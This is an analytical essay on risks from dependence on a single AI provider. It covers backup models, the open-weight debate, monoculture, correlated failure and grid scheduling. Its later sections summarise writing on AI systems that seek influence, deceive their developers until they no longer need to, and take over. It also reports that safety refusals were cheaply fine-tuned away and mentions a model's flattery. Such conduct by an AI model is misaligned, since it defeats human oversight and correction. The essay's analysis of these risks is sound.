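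- JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm, argued in July for the Atlantic Council that Washington should punish fraud and theft instead of banning models. He asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a ban on government purchases possible, but told CNBC, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that banning the models outright was not.

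The chairs did not propose a general ban, so the last two objections apply to only part of their proposal. Schnapper-Casteras himself accepts that the government may choose not to buy particular AI products.

### Keeping a small model as a backup

A deployer can use a hosted model for most of its work and keep a small model on its own machines for the functions it cannot interrupt. The small model also works when the deployer's internet connection fails, which would make a second hosted provider unreachable too.

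Small models need far less hardware. One with 30 billion weights takes up about 30 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it fits on a single graphics card. Two workstations at an assumed $15,000 each would cost the hospital group $7,500 a year over four years, compared with $250,000 for the two large servers. The group would still need someone to maintain the workstations, but probably not a full-time engineer.

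Whether the small model should do the same job as the large one depends on how often it makes serious errors. If the hosted API is down 0.5% of the time, the hospital group has to write about 6,000 of its 1.2 million notes another way each year. Typing them at five minutes each would take doctors 500 hours. Using the small model during outages would save most of that time. But if it makes serious errors in 6% of notes and the hosted model does in 2%, about 240 more notes would contain serious errors than if the hosted model had written them. The time saved wouldn't justify those errors unless doctors checked the notes more closely than usual.

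The hospital would do better to use the small model to transcribe the consultation, and store the text until the hosted model is back. OpenAI's Whisper, an open-weight speech model with about 1.5 billion weights, is small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card. It sometimes invents sentences that nobody spoke, so the hospital should also keep the recording. The doctor gets the note later than usual, but the content of the consultation is kept.

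Small models are best suited to short, repetitive tasks whose results a person or a program can check. They can sort messages by urgency, copy fields from a form into a database, or score card payments for fraud. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. According to an article on longform.social, an Nvidia paper found that small models can do most of the routine steps in an agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest ones. This is weak evidence for a hospital or a bank, whose routine steps may be quite different.

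A small backup model is unsuited to long agent tasks. Even Ergo, which is dozens of times larger than a model that fits on one card, scored only 20.5 on Amazon's very long tasks. For these tasks, the deployer has to wait for the hosted model or switch to a second provider.

Like a second provider, a local backup needs regular use. A bank could have its small fraud model score every payment all year and compare the results with the hosted model's. The bank would then know how many more missed frauds to expect during an outage, and the time *F* until the fallback works would be close to zero.

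### Does releasing weights trade dependence for misuse?

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter supporting open-weight models. The published text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". Customers who can run a model wherever they like keep control of their data and avoid lock-in. Outside researchers can also examine the weights and find flaws that a provider might miss. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

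Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that he agreed with much of it, including its point about customers' control, and had never wanted a ban. But he doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

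Both sides have a financial stake, since Anthropic earns its money from hosted models and many of the signatories sell chips or cloud computing to people who run open ones. The Next Web also points out that Anthropic objected to the June 2026 suspension, arguing that other models had the same ability, which is close to the letter's argument.

There is fairly strong evidence that safeguards on open weights are easy to remove. The House chairs cite an assessment of the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in which testers cut its refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. An American developer had found that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier,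 analysis finds* (2026) cites the UK's AI institute, which put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. Keeping a closed model's weights secret may therefore give defenders only a few months to repair their systems before attackers can download a similar model.

Most deployers could protect themselves with a local model that lacks dangerous abilities. A hospital that wants to keep writing notes during an outage needs a model that can transcribe and summarise, which doesn't require the ability to attack a network or design a virus. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. The dispute is about the most capable models, which few organisations need as a backup.

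Security teams are the hard case, because they need the dangerous ability itself. According to Schnapper-Casteras, when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026, hosted models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, and its staff used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines instead. A provider could install a closed model without the usual filters on the premises of defenders it trusts. That would avoid releasing the weights to everyone, but each installation would create another copy that could be stolen.

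## Could the failure of one provider become a catastrophe?

The outages and faulty updates described so far all ended within hours, days or weeks. Some writers fear a failure that would do far greater harm. An emergency planner might call a failure a catastrophe if thousands of people died or a country lost its electricity for weeks. Writers on AI safety often use the word for something worse, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

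The argument that dependence on one provider could lead to a catastrophe depends on four premises all being true: many critical services come to rely on one model, a failure reaches them at the same time, nobody can take over the model's work in time, and nobody can undo the harm. Each of these can make the others more likely. For instance, an organisation that relies heavily on a model has probably cut the staff who could do its work.

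What each premise requires depends on whether the model stops or keeps working but acts wrongly.

| Premise | If the model stops | If it acts wrongly but appears to work |
|---|---|---|
| Critical services rely on one model | They cannot do the job without it | They act on its answers, even if they could do without them |
| The failure reaches them together | One outage stops them all | The same error pushes them all in the same direction |
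| Nobody can take over in time | Fallbacks start too late or are too small | Nobody notices in time, or the service cannot run with the model switched off |
| Nobody can undo the harm | The outage outlasts what people can survive | Wrong actions do permanent damage before the repair |

### Software monoculture

The worry about shared software is older than hosted AI. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) raised it about Microsoft Windows, which had 94% of the American consumer market in 2002, a dominance they called a monoculture. A worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) spreads fast in a monoculture because nearly all the computers have the same weaknesses. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against a worm that can infect the spares too. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system run on more than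 half the computers in a critical industry or in government.

According to The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*, a trade association whose members objected to Microsoft's market power commissioned their report, though the association says the authors reached their conclusions independently. In *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg objected that attackers go after any popular system. Geer had also said that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad". Gartenberg's point is a good reason not to move everyone from Windows to one rival, but a weaker objection to dividing the market, because a worm written for one system would usually leave the others running.

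An outage of a hosted model can stop every service that calls it, without a worm having to spread between them. But actual outages have often been partial, including OpenAI's in June 2025.

A limit on market share may also protect less than it seems. CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed less than 1% of Windows computers in July 2024, yet researchers detected disruptions at a third of the American hospitals they scanned. A regulator would need to know which services use a model, as well as how many customers it has.

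If the model acts wrongly, it also matters whether its errors all go in the same direction. Suppose 100 electricity companies of equal size each forecast tomorrow's demand with an error of about 3%. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the national forecast is off by only about 0.3% (3 ÷ √100). If all 100 companies use one model with the same bias, the national forecast is off by the full 3%. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was a shared bias of this kind, while the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers that August were closer to random noise.

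Most critical services currently seem able to work without a hosted model, so the premise that they rely on one is weak for outages. It holds more easily for wrong answers, because a doctor may act on a model's faulty note even if the hospital could have done without it.

### Tight coupling and the time to take over

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small failures spread, starting with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Perrow (2012) explains in *Getting to Catastrophe* that parts of a complex system can interact in ways that no designer expected and no operator understands. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failure spreads before anyone can stop it. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), quoted in *When accidents are normal*, defines tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". He thought that systems with both properties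 would eventually have accidents however careful their operators were. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

OpenAI's December 2024 outage fits this description fairly well, because nobody expected a monitoring tool to lock engineers out of their own controls. Stored network addresses kept the system working for a while, but they also hid the fault as it spread.

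Morris and colleagues also call the CrowdStrike outage a normal accident, but this is more doubtful. Perrow reserved the term for accidents that happen even though everyone tries very hard to be safe, and he excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima because he blamed their managers. CrowdStrike's managers could be blamed too, since they could have chosen a staged rollout.

Perrow concluded that people should abandon some dangerous systems, including existing nuclear power stations. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. They argue that redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered, and that spare parts and extra safety devices do add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core.

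Engineers can loosen the coupling instead. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Perrow also favoured modular designs, in which a failure stays within one part of the system.

For a service that uses a hosted model, the slack is the time between the model's failure and the first harm. If the model acts wrongly, harm may occur before anyone notices. The deployer may then have to switch the model off, which is unsafe if the service cannot withstand an outage.

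### Christiano's correlated automation failure

People could rebuild after most failures of this kind. A provider can restart a stopped model because the weights still exist. An outage would cause lasting harm mainly if it cut off something like electricity or water long enough to kill people. A model that acts wrongly could do permanent damage faster, for example by deleting records and their backups. A country could recover from either, though it would suffer heavy losses.

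*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a failure from which people could not recover. He imagines a society that has automated much of its economy, government and military. Training may have produced some AI systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. These systems behave well while that serves them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failure worsens the disturbance, which exposes more systems to conditions unlike those they trained on, and they fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. He distinguishes it from a normal accident because it leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot get rid of.

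In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says people might be unable to take over the work because the world the AI systems ran could become hard for people to understand. The systems would be numerous and fast, and would have seen far more data about their fields than any person.

In Christiano's account, the same shock disrupts many systems and changes what they stand to gain by misbehaving. He does not assume that the systems all come from one provider, but it is natural to infer that their failures would be more closely linked if they all ran the same model. He offers the story as an illustration and writes that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely".

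### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in the institute's *AGI Ruin* that alignment, the work of making an AI's goals safe for people, must succeed on the "first critical try". He reasons that once an AI can kill everyone, a mistake in its goals would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Yudkowsky doubts that what developers learn from experimenting on weaker systems will carry over to more capable ones. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked, and problems that developers fixed earlier may return. A system that can deceive its developers may also look well aligned until it no longer needs to.

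Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) defines the critical point more exactly, as the moment when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. One system might do this alone, several might coordinate, or many might seek power separately but too close together in time for people to stop them all. People may be able to contain one escaped system before a second escapes six months later, but they are much less likely to manage it if the second escapes within a few days.

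Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that the critical try must succeed, but thinks developers can learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand. He expects AI abilities to grow gradually, so slightly weaker systems will come first. However, companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

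The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more optimistic. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), which discusses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, he argues that continuous progress gives people "more than one chance to get it right". He expects increasingly large, visible failures long before any AI could kill everyone. But he concedes in the comments that models deeply integrated into infrastructure could do unlimited damage if they all suddenly acted maliciously at once.

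Yudkowsky answers that even with gradual progress, people can learn from some failures but not from one that "kills the observer". An online supplement to the book, reproduced in the discussion of Barak's essay, compares this to testing a future dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. If he behaves well while the townspeople can still remove him, that is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

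Clara Collier, another critic of the book, suspects that the real disagreement is over whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. She thinks it might, and objects that the book treats disaster as certain. She argues that an AI could far exceed human experts and still be unable to take over the world, because a takeover also depends on things like laboratory experiments and how people respond.

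Many researchers have moved towards the gradualist view, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, says developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover. Jan Leike of Anthropic also thinks safeguards can develop along with the models, but cautioned in early 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

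### What happens when every copy changes at once

None of these arguments covers a provider that replaces a model in all its deployments at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI came closest in an April 2023 statement, quoted by Willison (2023), in which he saw a safety opportunity in releasing a series of slightly better models instead of "infrequent major model upgrades". He was writing about the size of each upgrade, not how many customers receive it at once.

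Replacing a model everywhere at once seems to weaken the gradualist reply. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model, and a new version has a fault that takes three weeks to notice. If ten organisations switch each week, about 30 have the faulty version by the time someone notices, compared with all 1,000 if everyone switches on the first day. People can still learn from the larger failure if they survive it, but they have lost the chance to learn from a small one first.

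A slow rollout helps only if the fault appears before all 1,000 organisations are running the same weights. A model that would misbehave only during a war, or only once it had enough power to succeed, might pass every stage of the rollout. Carlsmith counts copies of the same weights as one agent if they pursue the same goals. By that reasoning, 1,000 deployments could amount to a single critical try, however slow the rollout. Using several different models would protect better, provided they did not share the flaw.

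In practice, providers rarely replace every copy at once, because some customers stay pinned to older snapshots.

### The case for central control

A provider that controls every copy of a model can repair it for all customers at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or recall it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Nobody can do either with weights that people have already downloaded.

Central monitoring has a similar advantage. If an attacker sends one suspicious request to each of 500 companies, each company sees only one, but the provider can see all 500.

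Old versions run by many separate owners can be more dangerous than one shared version. When the Slammer worm struck in 2003, Microsoft had already offered a patch for the flaw it exploited for six months. Geer and colleagues explain that many ordinary users did not understand patches, while operators of critical infrastructure could not risk installing a patch that might break something. Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days that year, so even willing customers struggled to keep up.

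Geer and colleagues' own reasoning offers some support for central hosting. They argue that an attack threatens a whole society if it hits a unique and indispensable target or spreads from machine to machine. Specialists can concentrate on defending a unique target, but they cannot defend millions of home computers. A hosted model is more like the unique target. Geer and colleagues briefly consider whether having Microsoft "as the head of a command structure" might be desirable. They answer with an economic argument about prices and innovation, and do not show that central command would be less safe.

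The ability to change every copy also makes it much easier for a provider to correct a model that turns out to have bad goals. A 2025 Anthropic essay proposes many largely independent ways to detect such goals and correct course, including after release. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that layers of protection help only if they do not tend to fail together. In the beta-factor model, three safeguards that each miss 10% of faults would together miss about 1.1% if a tenth of those misses had a common cause, compared with 0.1% if none did.

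Central control may well reduce the total harm from failures while making the worst failure more harmful. Suppose 1,000 hospitals share a model that has one serious fault a year, which the provider repairs in three days. That adds up to 3,000 hospital-days of faulty service a year. If the hospitals were instead split evenly among ten separately maintained models, each with one fault a year that took ten days to repair, the total would be 10,000. But the shared model's fault affects all 1,000 hospitals at once, while a fault in one of the ten affects 100. Patients could probably go elsewhere if 100 hospitals were affected, but not if all of them were. The risk of a catastrophe depends more on how many hospitals are affected at once than on the yearly total.

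A provider could reduce this risk without giving up central control. In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would scramble some of Windows Vista's code to make it more resistant to viruses and worms (CIO Insight, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Geer felt vindicated but insisted that the risks of monoculture remained. An AI provider could similarly divide its critical customers between two separately trained models and avoid updating both in the same week.

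### What past recoveries can show

Past quick recoveries are good evidence that providers can repair accidental faults in models that mostly advise people. They are weaker evidence about models with more authority, because they depended on conditions that could change. Engineers could still reach the faulty systems, though sometimes only after hours of trying, and the models did not resist the repair. Most answers also could not cause serious harm unless a person acted on them.

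Even a long record without catastrophe doesn't rule out a rare one. Suppose none of 5,000 past incidents caused a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true share of incidents that cause one could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. At 500 incidents a year, that would allow about one catastrophe every three years. Nobody expects a rate that high from today's chatbots, mainly because their capabilities are limited. The count of past incidents adds little evidence.

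Past recoveries don't settle the dispute about critical tries either, because both sides expect people to recover from failures while AI systems are too weak to take over. Barak expects failures to grow visibly before AI systems become strong enough to do so. Christiano warned in 2019 that if people become good at stopping small failures early, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

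### Two ways to schedule a power grid

Grid operators plan a day ahead which power stations will run and how much each will produce. Supply has to match demand almost exactly at every moment, so operators keep some capacity in reserve. Suppose ten neighbouring operators use the same hosted model to make these plans. Each has a demand of 40 gigawatts and one gigawatt in reserve, and one day the model underestimates everyone's demand by 3%, or 1.2 gigawatts each.

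If the model only drafts the schedule, an engineer at each company checks it the evening before. In an outage, the engineers have hours to adapt yesterday's schedule or use older software. If the draft is wrong, any of the ten engineers can notice and warn the others. If each has a 70% chance of noticing, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten miss the error is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). If approval has become a formality and each has only a 5% chance of noticing, it rises to about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The real chances are probably higher in both cases, because the engineers all see the same plausible figures.

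Now suppose the model issues the schedules itself and adjusts them every few minutes. Each operator uses up its reserve and is still 0.2 gigawatts short. If only one operator were short, it could buy power from its neighbours, which would have nine gigawatts to spare, but they are all short as well. The total shortage is two gigawatts out of 400, or 0.5%, and the operators could cover it by disconnecting some customers in turn, which would be unpleasant but not catastrophic. A larger error during a storm could overload power lines and black out the whole region, and damaged transformers can take months to replace. The provider's data centres also need electricity, so a blackout that outlasted their backup generators would stop the model that the operators relied on to restore power.

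The two arrangements differ mainly in whether people can take over in time. In both, ten operators rely on one model, the same error reaches them all at once, and a broken transformer is equally hard to replace. Engineers who approve a model's drafts have hours to find a mistake, while those who watch a model issue instructions may have only minutes, and after a few years there may be too few of them to run the grid by hand.

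Operators could regain some of that time by loosening the coupling, much as air traffic control does. A separate program could make a simple demand forecast and hold back any schedule that differed from it by more than 2%. If the simple forecast was accurate, this check would stop the 3% error. But it would also hold back correct schedules on unusual days, such as during a storm, when a simple forecast is least reliable and operators have the least time to decide whether to trust it or the schedule.
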